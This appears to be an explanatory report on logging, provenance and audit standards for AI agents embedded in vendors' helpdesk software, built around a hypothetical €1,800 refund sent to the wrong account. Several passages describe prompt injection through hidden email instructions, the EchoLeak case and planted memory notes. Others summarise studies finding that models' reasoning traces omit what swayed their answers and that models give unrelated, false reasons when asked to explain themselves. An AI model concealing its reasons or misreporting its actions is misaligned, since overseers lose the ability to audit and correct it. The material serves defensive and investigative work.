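# Logging and provenance requirements for AI agents in third-party software

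## Agents inside vendors' software and the records they leave

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, which are outside programs it can call, such as an order database or a payment service. A language model on its own produces text in response to a prompt. An agent can book a flight or close a support ticket because its software connects the model to tools and feeds each result back into the model's next input. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares a language model on its own to a copilot and an agent to an autopilot.

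Many companies now use AI agents built into software they already rent. When such an agent makes a mistake, whoever investigates has to rely mostly on stored records. Logging means creating those records, and provenance is evidence of where something, such as a decision or a piece of software, came from. Logging and establishing provenance are both harder for an agent inside a vendor's product because the evidence is scattered among several companies.

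Researchers define "agent" differently. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 prominent products, including only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, change things in their environment, and work from a loosely specified request. Thirteen of the 30 were business platforms. On several of these, an event such as a new email triggers the agent, which then runs without human involvement.

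### Who controls an embedded agent

When a retailer builds its own agent to handle refunds, its engineers choose the model, write the prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model with each request), connect the tools and run the surrounding code. They can log every step of that code, and if they log too little, they can add more logging themselves.

An embedded agent is one that a vendor supplies as part of its platform and runs largely on its own systems. One example is Fin, the agent in Intercom's helpdesk platform. According to Sher's *Intercom AI Products*, a guide for customers' lawyers and security staff, the customer (the organisation that uses the platform) supplies help articles, guidance on how the agent should behave and procedures for it to follow, and has to test all of these before going live. Intercom chooses the models, and *AI model training and fine-tuning* (Doyle,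 2025) confirms that customers cannot select among them. Some of the models are Intercom's own, others come from suppliers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a single product may use several.

The vendor's choice of model can also change from one hour to the next. *How Zendesk ensures you always get the best LLM for the job*, by Zendesk vice president Pratapani, describes how the helpdesk company picks a model for each task, moves traffic to another provider when one slows down, and tests new models in live experiments. Pratapani presents this as an advantage, and for reliability it probably is. For anyone investigating later, it means that two refunds an hour apart may have come from different models, and the retailer would have had little reason to notice. Some vendors let customers choose the model provider. ServiceNow's *Select the LLM for AI agents and agentic workflows* describes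 a setting for this and tells administrators to retest their existing agents after changing it.

A customer can be responsible for an agent it only partly controls. Under Intercom's *Additional Product Terms* (2026), the customer is responsible for its use of the agent and for the agent's output, including actions as well as text. The customer must also secure the connections to outside services, but may not try to discover the prompts unless the law overrides that ban. The output counts as the customer's data, but Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) disclaim any archiving service. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built under such arrangements as a joint product of the platform and the business user, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed. For many of the business agents they surveyed, public documents did not make clear whether anyone could monitor an individual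 run.

### A refund to the wrong account

In a hypothetical case, a shopper returns a €1,800 camera and emails the retailer to ask for a refund. An agent embedded in the retailer's helpdesk platform handles the request and sends the €1,800 to an account that is not hers. Products on sale today already handle refunds. Intercom's *Fin AI Agent for Ecommerce* advertises an agent that checks a damaged-item claim against the retailer's policy and issues the refund within one conversation.

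A run is everything an agent does from receiving a task to finishing it. This one begins when the email reaches the vendor's platform. The vendor's software combines its own prompt, the retailer's refund policy, the email and the earlier messages in the thread into an input for the model. It sends the input to the model provider, the company that supplies the language model, and the model returns a request to look up the order. The vendor's software looks up the order, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This time the model returns an instruction to refund €1,800, along with an account number. The vendor's software passes the instruction to the payment service, using a credential that the retailer supplied when it connected the two systems. The payment service issues the refund, and the agent writes to tell the shopper that her money is on its way.

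Several things could have gone wrong. A fraudster may have written the email. The model may have copied an account number from an older message in the thread, or the order lookup may have returned another shopper's details. The retailer's policy may not have made clear which account to use, or the vendor may have switched models that morning. Each cause requires a different repair, and quite possibly a different company would have to pay for it, but the shopper can't tell which one occurred.

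Four companies hold fragments of the evidence:

| Company | What it can hold | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer (the customer) | The conversation, the order, its refund policy, its settings for the agent | The full input to the model; which model ran |
| Helpdesk company (the platform vendor) | The assembled input, the model's replies, the tool calls, the versions in use | Events inside the payment service; anything the retailer's staff agreed elsewhere |
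| Model provider | The input and output of each model call, often only for a moment | What the vendor's software did with the output |
| Payment service (the tool provider) | The instruction it received, the credential, the account it paid, the time | The email, the policy, the reason for the refund |

The vendor can see more of what an embedded agent does than anyone else can. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observes that an agent's operator can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the traffic to its own service. The paper calls the operator the "deployer", a description that fits the vendor when the agent is embedded in its software. However, an operator may decide to store little of what it sees, out of respect for users' privacy.

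The model provider's part of the record is the most likely to be missing. Sher writes that Intercom's outside providers do not persistently store inputs or outputs. Zendesk describes a similar arrangement with OpenAI, which holds requests and responses only in memory while serving them. This protects the shopper's data but removes the only outside copy a reviewer could have used to check the vendor's version of the prompt. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible where a provider keeps nothing.

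Networked systems had the same fragmentation before language models. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) noted that a data flow usually stops being visible where the data passes from one organisation to the next. Prompts have made this worse because several companies can each add instructions to the same input, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company sees only its own. Control is similarly divided, and *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) says this makes it hard to trace a system's behaviour to one component or company.

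### What a reviewer has to find out

Whoever reviews the refund afterwards has six questions to answer:

1. What did the agent see? This covers the email as it reached the model, and everything the vendor's software placed around it.
2. What did the agent do? The reviewer needs each tool call with the values it carried, above all the account number, and the result.
3. On whose authority did it act? A member of staff may have approved this payment, or a standing rule may have allowed refunds of that size, or neither.
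4. Which versions of the model, prompt, code and tools were running?
5. Why did the agent act as it did?
6. What is missing from the record?

Now suppose the retailer can find only an ordinary log line: `14:02:11 refund issued EUR 1800.00 by svc-helpdesk status=ok`. `svc-helpdesk` is a service account, a login for a program instead of a person. The line shows the time and the amount, which answers part of the second question, but not the account that received the money. If every refund made through the helpdesk uses that login, the retailer can't tell from the line whether the agent or an employee issued this one. The line also omits the email, the versions and the reason. Nor can the retailer tell from it whether the agent sent a second refund that no one logged.

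Longer log entries help, but they can still fail to show whether an action was authorized. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented teaching case about a firm whose agent sends documents by email. The firm's policy requires a person to approve a permission for each such email in advance, and a separate server issues these permissions. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation under a named user's account, and the mail gateway's log shows the delivery. The permission server's log is complete for the period but contains no permission covering the email. The email therefore broke the policy, even though the agent's chat interface had logged a confirmation.

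Zhao and colleagues argue that whether to trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. In the refund case, the payment service's entry carries special weight because it is a boundary record, one made by the service that carried out the action, independently of the agent's own account.

The hardest question to answer is why the agent acted as it did. Many models write out text while working out what to do. This text, called a reasoning trace, may show, for example, that the model mistook an old account number for the current one. Ezell and colleagues count reasoning traces among the most widely useful evidence in an investigation, but they warn that a trace does not always match the process that produced the action. A reviewer should therefore treat it as a lead and check it against the inputs and tool calls.

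To answer the last question, the reviewer has to compare the log with a second one that somebody else keeps, because no field in a log can show an event that nobody recorded. For instance, the reviewer can check the agent's list of refunds and the payment service's list for entries that appear in only one of them. Even this sometimes fails. In the case that Zhao and colleagues construct, the agent's entry for another email names no permission, and the firm has lost the permission server's log for that hour in a storage migration. They judge that email "undecidable", which seems right and more useful than a guess.

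### Records, traces and two kinds of provenance

The log line above is a record, which is one stored entry about one event in a run. A trace is the linked records of a whole run, and it lets a reviewer follow the refund in order from the email to the payment. To link the records, each system has to store a shared identifier with its own entries. A company can arrange this fairly easily within its own software, but when a run spans four companies' software, they all have to agree on the identifier.

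An audit trail is a set of records that an organisation keeps so that someone else can check its conduct later. A trace may fall well short of this, for example if the vendor's engineers can edit it or if it is deleted after a week. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the standard that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. Where several agents work together, it makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping the trail coherent across organisations. By the same reasoning, the vendor would be responsible in the refund case, since only its software is involved in every step.

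Decision provenance is the chain from an action back to the inputs, instructions and approvals that led to it. Singh and colleagues, who introduced the term, also included the effects that follow from a decision. The later *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) describes the underlying information: where data came from and went, how each component processed it, and the surrounding context, such as system settings and the state of the business process. For the refund, the chain would run from the payment to the account number in the instruction, then to the message or database entry where that number first appeared.

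Component provenance is evidence of which model, prompt, code and tool versions were running, and where they came from. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes that auditors record the model's family and version, the toolchain, the guardrails (filters and rules that block certain inputs or actions) and the run-time configuration. The run-time configuration is easy to lose because a vendor's documentation normally describes the current product. Ezell and colleagues add change logs, which help an investigator see whether a recent update introduced the fault. A company can have one kind of provenance without the other. The retailer might trace the wrong account number to an old message in the thread and still not know that the vendor had changed models twenty minutes earlier.

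### What people use the records for

Monitoring software mostly serves debugging. The engineers who operate an agent want errors, response times and detailed transcripts across thousands of runs, and they can often discard these records once they have fixed the fault. *AuditWeave* (2026) contrasts this with the work of a reviewer, who starts from a single conclusion and wants the evidence for it, in order, with some assurance that nobody has altered it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) compares ordinary monitoring tools with other approaches and finds that the monitoring tools address neither who was responsible for an action nor whether the record is intact.

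A security investigator needs to find out whether somebody attacked the agent. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the retailer. This technique is known as prompt injection. The investigator needs the exact text that reached the model, including hidden passages, because a summary of the email could omit the attack. The investigator also needs records of other runs, since the same sender may have tried the attack on several shoppers' accounts.

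A regulatory audit tends to look across many runs. The auditor may want to know whether every refund above a certain limit in a given quarter had an approval, and most of the text of shoppers' emails is irrelevant to that. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that an auditor's view should include the policy and model versions, the scope of each credential, and each time someone overrode a control. The auditor also needs a way to check that no runs are missing.

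Litigation is again about the single payment, and who must make good the loss. The retailer, the vendor and the payment service have contracts with one another, and Singh and colleagues note that contractual accountability depends on finding which party committed the breach and so owes a remedy. Each side has reason to challenge records that damage its case, so who wrote an entry and who has had access to it since can matter as much as its content. The records also have to be kept until the dispute starts, which may be long after the engineers stopped needing them.

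The shopper needs far less detail than any of these people. *When Agents Act Unwatched* would show an affected person only the action that involved her, the basis claimed for it, the provider responsible and the remedy. The shopper should learn that her €1,800 went to someone else's account, on what grounds the agent sent it there, which company is responsible for the mistake and how she can get the money back. She doesn't need the model's version number, and the full trace might well reveal the bank details of the stranger who received her refund.

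## What a record of an agent's decision should contain

The shopper, the auditor and the court each need only part of the trace, but that part has to be recorded while the agent is running. Companies therefore have to decide in advance which fields to record, and researchers have published several lists of options since 2024.

### Four proposals

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed overseeing AI agents through activity logs, real-time monitoring, and identifiers showing that an agent took part in an interaction. Real-time monitoring might stop a wrong payment, but it doesn't have to store anything, so a reviewer who arrives a month later may find no record. An activity log stores some of the agent's inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues don't specify how many, but they suggest keeping more detail when the risk is higher. A log might hold anything from summaries of the most significant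 actions to a record of everything the agent did. They also point out that harm can surface after an agent has stopped running, and that a user may start a second agent with the first one's memory to continue the same work. A reviewer would then need both agents' logs.

Ezell and colleagues are more specific, because they start from the possible causes of an incident and work back to the evidence. They sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training or standing prompt. Contextual factors are conditions the agent met during that run, such as a vague refund policy or hidden instructions in an email. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term does not imply a human-like mind. In the refund case, the agent might have overlooked the shopper's current account number, mistaken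 an old one for it, gone ahead although two numbers conflicted, or garbled the digits.

Ezell and colleagues then identify which groups of factors each kind of evidence can help investigate. The standing prompt helps only with system factors. The user's message, retrieved text and nearly all information about the tools help only with contextual factors. Very few items help with all three groups: the reasoning trace, the model's responses and actions, metadata such as timestamps, and the settings and access that an investigator needs to run the system again. A vendor that stores its own prompts but discards retrieved text therefore limits its ability to find contextual causes.

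Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by emailing hidden instructions. The public advisories described what happened. To work out why the model complied, they say, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the change logs for Copilot's defences. They don't expect a published report to include all of this. It could contain a redacted log, while the company keeps the full one for investigators who ask.

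*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what a report on an attacked agent should cover. An attacker may set up the attack long before the harmful run, so the list includes everything the agent read from its memory and every change it wrote there. It also separates what the agent could do by design from what it did, for its autonomy, its tools and the other agents it worked with. The paper compares this difference to phone apps that request more permissions than they use. Other fields cover the delegation chain (the people and agents through whom authority passed), the boundaries between trusted and untrusted components, and all messages between agents.

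The list by Pustozerova and colleagues includes the authentication tokens that an agent used, but anyone who read a log of working tokens could use them to make payments. Recording each token's identifier instead would serve a reviewer equally well. The list is based on expert opinion, not on trials in real investigations, and it doesn't specify which fields should be compulsory.

The guidance on agents from the 2026 Singapore meeting on AI safety is less detailed about log fields, but it divides the work between developers and deployers. Developers build the logging and give users a way to see what the agent did on their behalf. Deployers adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs against tampering, and set up alerts. This division suits a company that installs an agent on its own servers. When the agent is embedded in a vendor's software, the retailer is the deployer but can't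 protect a log in the vendor's database against tampering, so the vendor has to do most of both jobs.

| Field | Chan and colleagues | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues | Singapore guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model inputs | Some or all, depending on risk | All, including standing prompt and retrieved text | Full context, in a tamper-proof form | Inputs |
| Tool calls | Each use and its output | Calls, results, errors, state of the tool before and after | Tools available and tools used, with arguments and responses | Calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes |
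| Reasoning trace | A possible category | Yes | All of it | Yes, including rejected plans |
| Memory | How the agent manages it | Data that tools hold about the user | Every read and write | Not listed |
| Versions | Changes to the agent, such as new weights | Model, system, tools, settings, change logs | Tools, external data, protocols | Not listed |
| Authority | Left to agent identifiers | How the agent gained access to each tool | Identity, delegation chain, trust boundaries | Left to a separate principle on identity |
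| Autonomy | Not listed | Not listed | By design and in practice | Left to a separate principle on oversight |
| Other agents | Logs combined across agents | Logs of every model in the system | All messages and the protocols used | One coherent trail across organisations |

### Taking fields out of the refund record

A record should contain the full input to the model so that a reviewer can establish what the agent saw. Suppose the record of the €1,800 refund lacks only this field. The reviewer can see that the agent asked for a payment to an account ending in 4471, but not where the number came from. It could have been in the email, an older message or the order lookup, so the reviewer cannot tell fraud from confusion. The retailer's own copy of the email only partly helps, because the vendor's software may have shortened the thread or stripped its formatting before the model received it.

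A log that keeps the agent's input but omits the arguments and results of its tool calls still proves that the agent called the payment service, but not which account it named. The agent may have named the right one and the payment service made the mistake. The timing of each entry also matters. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an entry before each action, another after it, and one for any error. The entry made beforehand is useful when a connection drops. An agent might send a refund, receive no reply and send it again. A log that contains only confirmed actions would then show one refund, while the bank's records would show two.

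If an agent keeps notes between runs, the record should include each write to its memory. Three weeks before the camera refund, someone posing as the shopper might have told the helpdesk to send her refunds to the account ending in 4471, and the agent might have saved that as a note. The note would then appear in the agent's input for the refund with no sign of where it came from. With a record of memory writes, a reviewer could trace the note to the run in which the agent saved it, and then find other notes from the same sender. This works only if the old record still exists, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who plants material gradually may have started before the oldest surviving log.

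A record needs several fields to show what the agent was authorised to do. The retailer may have set the platform to require approval for any refund above €500, and an employee may have switched that rule off during a busy week. Only a record of the setting at 14:02, when the agent paid, would show whether it needed approval. If somebody did approve the refund, the record should include what was on their screen. If the screen showed only "Refund €1,800, camera", the employee did not approve the account number. If one agent sorts the mail and passes refunds to another, the record should also include the messages between them, because the error may have begun in a message such as "refund to the account on file", which would not appear in either agent's final output.

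Without version records, the retailer can't tell which model or prompt produced the mistake or find the other customers affected. If a change to the prompt at 13:40 caused the error, the retailer needs to check every refund since then, but it has no reason to start there if it doesn't know about the change.

A shared identifier links the vendor's entries to the payment service's, but it doesn't put them in order. Pustozerova and colleagues note that clocks on different machines disagree, so timestamps may give the wrong order. A sequence number establishes the order within the run. It also helps identify missing entries, because a jump from entry 17 to entry 19 shows that entry 18 is gone.

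If only the reasoning trace is missing, the reviewer can still answer five of the six questions. To answer the sixth, why the agent acted as it did, the reviewer would have to infer the reason from the inputs and actions or run the agent again.

### Explaining a run and replaying it

A log can explain why an agent issued a refund without containing enough information to reproduce the decision. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) makes this distinction for software development. An auditor can find out why a process accepted a piece of code without having the model generate the same text again. To do so, the auditor needs the version of the requirements, the state of the code beforehand, the task settings, the tool interactions and the results of the checks, all linked to the accepted code.

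Engineers use "replay" for two operations. One is playback, in which software steps through the run again and supplies the recorded answer wherever the original called the model or a tool. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that computes a fingerprint of each request and looks up the stored response with the same fingerprint. Playback gives the same result every time, so it can show whether the vendor's code passed the account number on correctly, but not whether the model would choose that number again.

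Re-execution calls the model again, and the result may differ. A model normally picks each piece of text at random from a set of likely candidates. Engineers can set the "temperature" to zero to remove this randomness, but *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that hosted models vary even then. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition changes the result slightly, and that order can depend on how many requests the provider is processing together. Some recent models don't accept a temperature setting.

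Ezell and colleagues say that reconstruction can require the same model version and runtime environment, and a retailer can't supply either if the provider has retired the model. Outside data changes too. If the order database now contains the corrected account number, a second lookup will return a different result. The reconstruction also has to use a copy of the payment service so that the retailer doesn't pay the €1,800 twice.

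Rerunning an agent's code can produce different results even when no model takes part. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a test environment made of simulated apps, and made 284 attempts to run the same code again. With the declared settings restored, 42 of the 71 runs matched the originals on printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of this 26-run difference was in printed output, and it fell to four, with one case unresolved, when Liu and Lu compared only the databases and test results. In one pair of runs, the same call to an app got the same response but changed the database differently, which would not have shown up in a log of requests and responses alone.

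*Causal Agent Replay* therefore reports how often a repeated action matches the original, instead of assuming that it will. A reviewer could run the refund 100 times against a copy of the payment service. If the model chose the wrong account in 40 of those runs, the retailer would have a recurring fault to fix. A hundred correct runs wouldn't rule out a fault, because one that appears 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 100 runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The reviewer would learn more by deleting the old message containing the number 4471 and running the agent another 100 times. If the wrong payments then stopped, that would be good evidence that the message had caused them.

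Recordings detailed enough for replay contain copies of prompts and tool arguments, which may include secrets or personal data. The testing tool in *Chronicle* (2026) removes sensitive values before it stores anything. In a dispute over a payment, simply deleting all account numbers would remove the one in question. Replacing each number with a consistent placeholder would be better, because a reviewer could still see that the payment and an old message contained the same number.

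### What a reasoning trace can prove

The Singapore guidance calls for developers to log how retrieved information influenced a decision, but nobody can yet record that directly. A vendor can store the reasoning trace if the model provider releases it. Researchers have run many experiments on whether traces mention what changed the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models on multiple-choice questions containing hints towards a particular answer. Where a hint had influenced the answer, the study checked whether the trace acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Surprisingly, the traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it.

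Young ran a similar test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Across 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement. When Young graded the same traces by a second method, the overall rate rose to 82.6%. A single percentage for the "faithfulness" of a model's reasoning therefore means little without the details of the test.

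*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 15 open-weight models that is closer to a refund decision than quiz questions are. Each model could learn something about the user, such as a political leaning, and might tailor its answer to fit. The information came either in the user's message or in a tool result, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as an email chain. Among the answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how many had traces that recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

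On every model, the traces recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool rather than a user message, and also when the model had to infer it from raw material. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points on one model to 77 on another. Gema and colleagues also instructed the models to attribute each piece of information to its source, which narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed because the instruction worsened the record of decisions based on user messages.

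In the refund run, an old account number would probably also reach the model through a tool, buried in raw text. The experiment dealt with opinions, not account numbers, so its figures don't apply here, but it suggests that a trace may be least complete where the retailer most needs it.

How faithful a trace is also depends on the difficulty of the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether the steps that 16 models wrote were necessary for the answer. Fewer than 18% were in general-purpose models, compared with 91% to 93% in two DeepSeek-R1 models working on mathematics. Earlier studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that traces tend to be faithful when the model cannot do the task without them. Copying an account number out of a thread takes little reasoning, so a trace of that step may be less faithful. *When Reasoning Traces Become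 Performative* (2026) tested nine open-weight models and found that a trace often continues after the model's answer is settled, so some of what reads like deliberation may be justification after the fact.

Vendors should still store reasoning traces, because the alternatives are often worse. One alternative is to ask the agent afterwards why it acted as it did. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the traces of three models, such as an instruction to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists. The expected names appeared more than 99% of the time without the insertion and became 56 to 93 percentage points less common with it, so the text in a trace can steer the output. But when the researchers asked why a name was missing, the models usually gave an unrelated reason. When the inserted reason was outrageous,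 they disclosed it in only 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. A retailer that asks an agent why it paid the wrong account should therefore expect an explanation that sounds plausible but may be false.

The agent's final message is another poor substitute. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that monitors did much worse when they saw only a model's actions than when they also saw its reasoning, though the monitored models were small and had an unusual design. Gema and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. A strong model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 0.71 to 0.73 at detecting tailored answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the trace added at most 0.019 to the score when the information came from user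 messages, and nothing measurable when it came from tools.

A reviewer can learn more from what a trace contains than from what it omits. If the trace includes "use the account from the March message", the reviewer can find that message, compare the account numbers and rerun the agent without the message. If the trace doesn't mention the message, the reviewer still can't rule out that it influenced the decision.

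### Helping a reviewer find the evidence

A run with 25 model calls produces a lot of text, most of it irrelevant to one wrong payment. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool built to help reviewers find the relevant part. The tool keeps the original records in order at the lowest level, groups related records into units, such as a command and its result, and then groups the units into phases of work, such as inspecting the data or checking the output. Labelled links show that one item used, produced, checked or supported another. In the refund case, following these links back from the payment would give its decision provenance.

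Kim and colleagues tried the tool on two sessions with a coding agent. In one, the agent analysed air-quality data, and the links led from its reported findings back through a plot and tables to the source file, including a failed script and its repair. In the other, the agent added a function to a software library. Its closing message mentioned one passing test run, but the trace showed that the agent had first tested the main behaviour, then noticed a problem with missing data, patched it and tested the patch separately, so a reviewer could see which test supported which part of the claim.

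In these demonstrations, Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers worked faster or caught more errors, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. They also acknowledge that a language model decides how to group and link the records and can get this wrong, so the tool keeps the original records visible beside the graph. A vendor could avoid some of this guesswork by recording links as the agent works. For instance, when its software adds an old message to the model's input, it can store where that message came from.

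### The cost of keeping everything

Suppose a refund run makes 25 model calls, averaging 30 kB of text each. Storing every call in full takes 25 × 30 kB = 750 kB per run. A retailer with 40,000 runs a month would accumulate 30 GB monthly, or 180 GB over six months, which fits on a laptop. A vendor with 5,000 customers of that size would need 900 TB over the same period.

Most of this is repetition, because the vendor's software typically sends the earlier conversation again with each call. If the standing prompt, the tool descriptions and the refund policy take up 17 kB of every call, and each call adds 1 kB of new text, the first call is 18 kB and the last 42 kB, which gives the average of 30 kB. If the vendor stores each piece of text only once per run, it needs 17 + 25 = 42 kB. The 17 kB is also identical in every run until somebody edits it, so one copy per version is enough.

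| Method | Per run | Per month | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call in full | 750 kB | 30 GB | 180 GB |
| Each piece once per run | 42 kB | 1.7 GB | 10 GB |
| Fixed text once for all runs | 25 kB | 1 GB | 6 GB |

To do this, the software computes a hash of each piece, a short fingerprint of its exact text, and stores the piece under that fingerprint. For each call, it then records the fingerprints of the previous input and the new piece. This adds less than 2 kB per run, and a reviewer can still rebuild every input exactly. But many records now depend on one copy, so losing an old version of the refund policy would damage the record of every run that used it. Images would also increase the storage needed, since one 3 MB photo of a damaged camera takes as much space as the full text of 100 calls.

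Disk space is thus a weak reason to keep sparse logs, at least for text. Chan and colleagues name more serious drawbacks of detailed logs, which take expertise to analyse and expose more of people's private lives.

### A working list of fields

The four proposals don't rank their fields by priority. The table below combines them, with a few additions from the refund example, and is not an official standard. The minimum fields should let a reviewer reconstruct a simple run. The recommended fields cover agents with memory, approvals and helpers. The high-stakes fields are for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, so they apply to an agent that can send €1,800 to a stranger. Ezell and colleagues would also keep logs for longer where an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases.

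| Subject | Minimum | Recommended, in addition | High-stakes, in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and order | Run identifier, time, sequence number | Identifier shared with each tool provider | Separate count of actions, kept by the tool provider |
| Inputs | User's message and retrieved text, as the model received them | Complete input to every model call | Original emails and attachments; source of each retrieved passage |
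| Actions | Each tool call, with arguments, result and errors | Entries both before and after each call | State of the order or account before and after |
| Authority | Identity the agent used; person or rule that allowed the action | Delegation chain; approval settings in force | What the approver saw; trust boundaries |
| Versions | Model, prompt and agent code | Tool versions, model settings, change log | Preserved components or access for re-execution |
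| Memory | Notes the agent read during the run | Every write, linked to the run that made it | Copy of the memory before and after |
| Other agents | Which agents took part | All messages between them | Each agent's permissions; protocol versions |
| Reasoning | None | Reasoning trace, where the model provider releases it | Trace kept as long as the record of actions |

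## Audit-log and provenance standards

No single published standard covers every field in that working list. Security engineers wrote the oldest relevant standards for ordinary computer systems. Others come from software monitoring, data science and software supply-chain security, and committees are still drafting the ones for AI. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, so a retailer that wants its helpdesk vendor to follow one usually has to negotiate that before signing.

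### Security logging

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security and privacy controls, Special Publication 800-53. Federal agencies must apply it to their systems, and many vendors follow it so that they can sell to those agencies. Control AU-3 lists six things that an audit record has to establish. The retailer's log line, `14:02:11 refund issued EUR 1800.00 by svc-helpdesk status=ok`, establishes only some of them:

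| AU-3 element | In the retailer's log line |
|---|---|
| Type of event | A refund |
| When it occurred | 14:02:11, with no date or time zone |
| Where it occurred | Missing |
| Source of the event | Missing; the login doesn't show which program or machine sent the request |
| Outcome | `status=ok` |
| Identity of the people, subjects and objects involved | A shared login; the receiving account is missing |

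Neighbouring controls fill in some of the gaps. AU-2 requires an organisation to decide which types of event to log, and AU-12 requires its systems to produce those records. AU-8 requires timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time or with a stated offset from it. For systems of moderate or high impact, an enhancement to AU-3 adds further details of the organisation's choosing. NIST's examples are the access rule that applied and the individual behind a group account. A retailer that applied all of this might get a line like the following:

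`2026-09-14T14:02:11+02:00 payments refund.create EUR 1800.00 to=...4471 by=svc-helpdesk agent=refund-agent rule=auto-refund from=helpdesk-worker-3 status=ok`

This is a much better record. It shows that the agent made the payment, which account received it and which rule allowed it. It doesn't show where the number ending in 4471 came from, because AU-3 describes single events and the mistake happened in an earlier one, when the model read the thread. The retailer could add model calls to its list of events under AU-2, but nothing in the catalogue requires it to, and only the vendor could produce the records.

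One control, AU-16, does call for organisations to coordinate audit information that passes between them. NIST acknowledges that it is often hard to preserve a person's identity from one organisation to the next. The first system tends to record who made the request, while later systems record only that it came from someone authorised. This is how the payment service ends up with `svc-helpdesk`. AU-16 is not in any of NIST's three standard sets of controls, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an organisation has to choose to add it.

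NIST's Special Publication 800-92, a 2006 guide to managing security logs, advises on generating, transmitting, storing, analysing and disposing of logs. NIST released a draft revision in 2023 that recast it as a planning guide. The original is still useful for reconciling logs whose formats and times differ, a problem that the refund raises. A retailer could follow it to decide who collects the helpdesk and payment logs and how to line them up. It doesn't prescribe fields for a record, so the retailer would need another source for what an agent's log should contain.

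NIST has started to adapt its catalogue to AI through overlays, which are selections of controls adjusted for one kind of system. It proposed five in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) still listed both as proposed use cases. The project was called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", or COSAiS, until that month, when NIST renamed it because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The only outline released so far, a discussion draft from January 2026, covers predictive AI. A vendor that claims to follow NIST's controls for agents is therefore relying on its own interpretation of the general catalogue.

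### The draft standard on AI system logging

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. The draft they put to a vote in November 2025 appears in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*. The final draft that followed in spring 2026 may differ in detail. In such documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The November draft uses "can" for much of what would help in the refund case.

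Clause 5 defines a log and its entries. An entry can contain a timestamp, the component or person that produced it, an event type code, the data itself and a severity rating. Under the draft, a log can also include decisions, such as approving a transaction, so a refund could be logged. Logging functions must also make links between events traceable, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A vendor could justify leaving out a link by arguing that any one of these conditions is not met.

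The vendor would at least have to write down its justification. Under the same clause, the technical documentation must explain the criteria for choosing which events to log, the precision of timestamps, and any limits that come from storage or privacy. It must also specify what the system does when logging fails, for instance because log memory is full. The retailer could then see, before buying the product, that the vendor had decided not to keep retrieved text.

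Clause 6 covers design, and nearly all of its requirements depend on risk. The organisation must consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which are relevant and which to log. The draft recommends that entries carry timestamps and, where feasible, appear in the order the events happened. Because these are only recommendations, a vendor can omit both, which makes them weaker than the working list's sequence numbers for a run that spans several machines.

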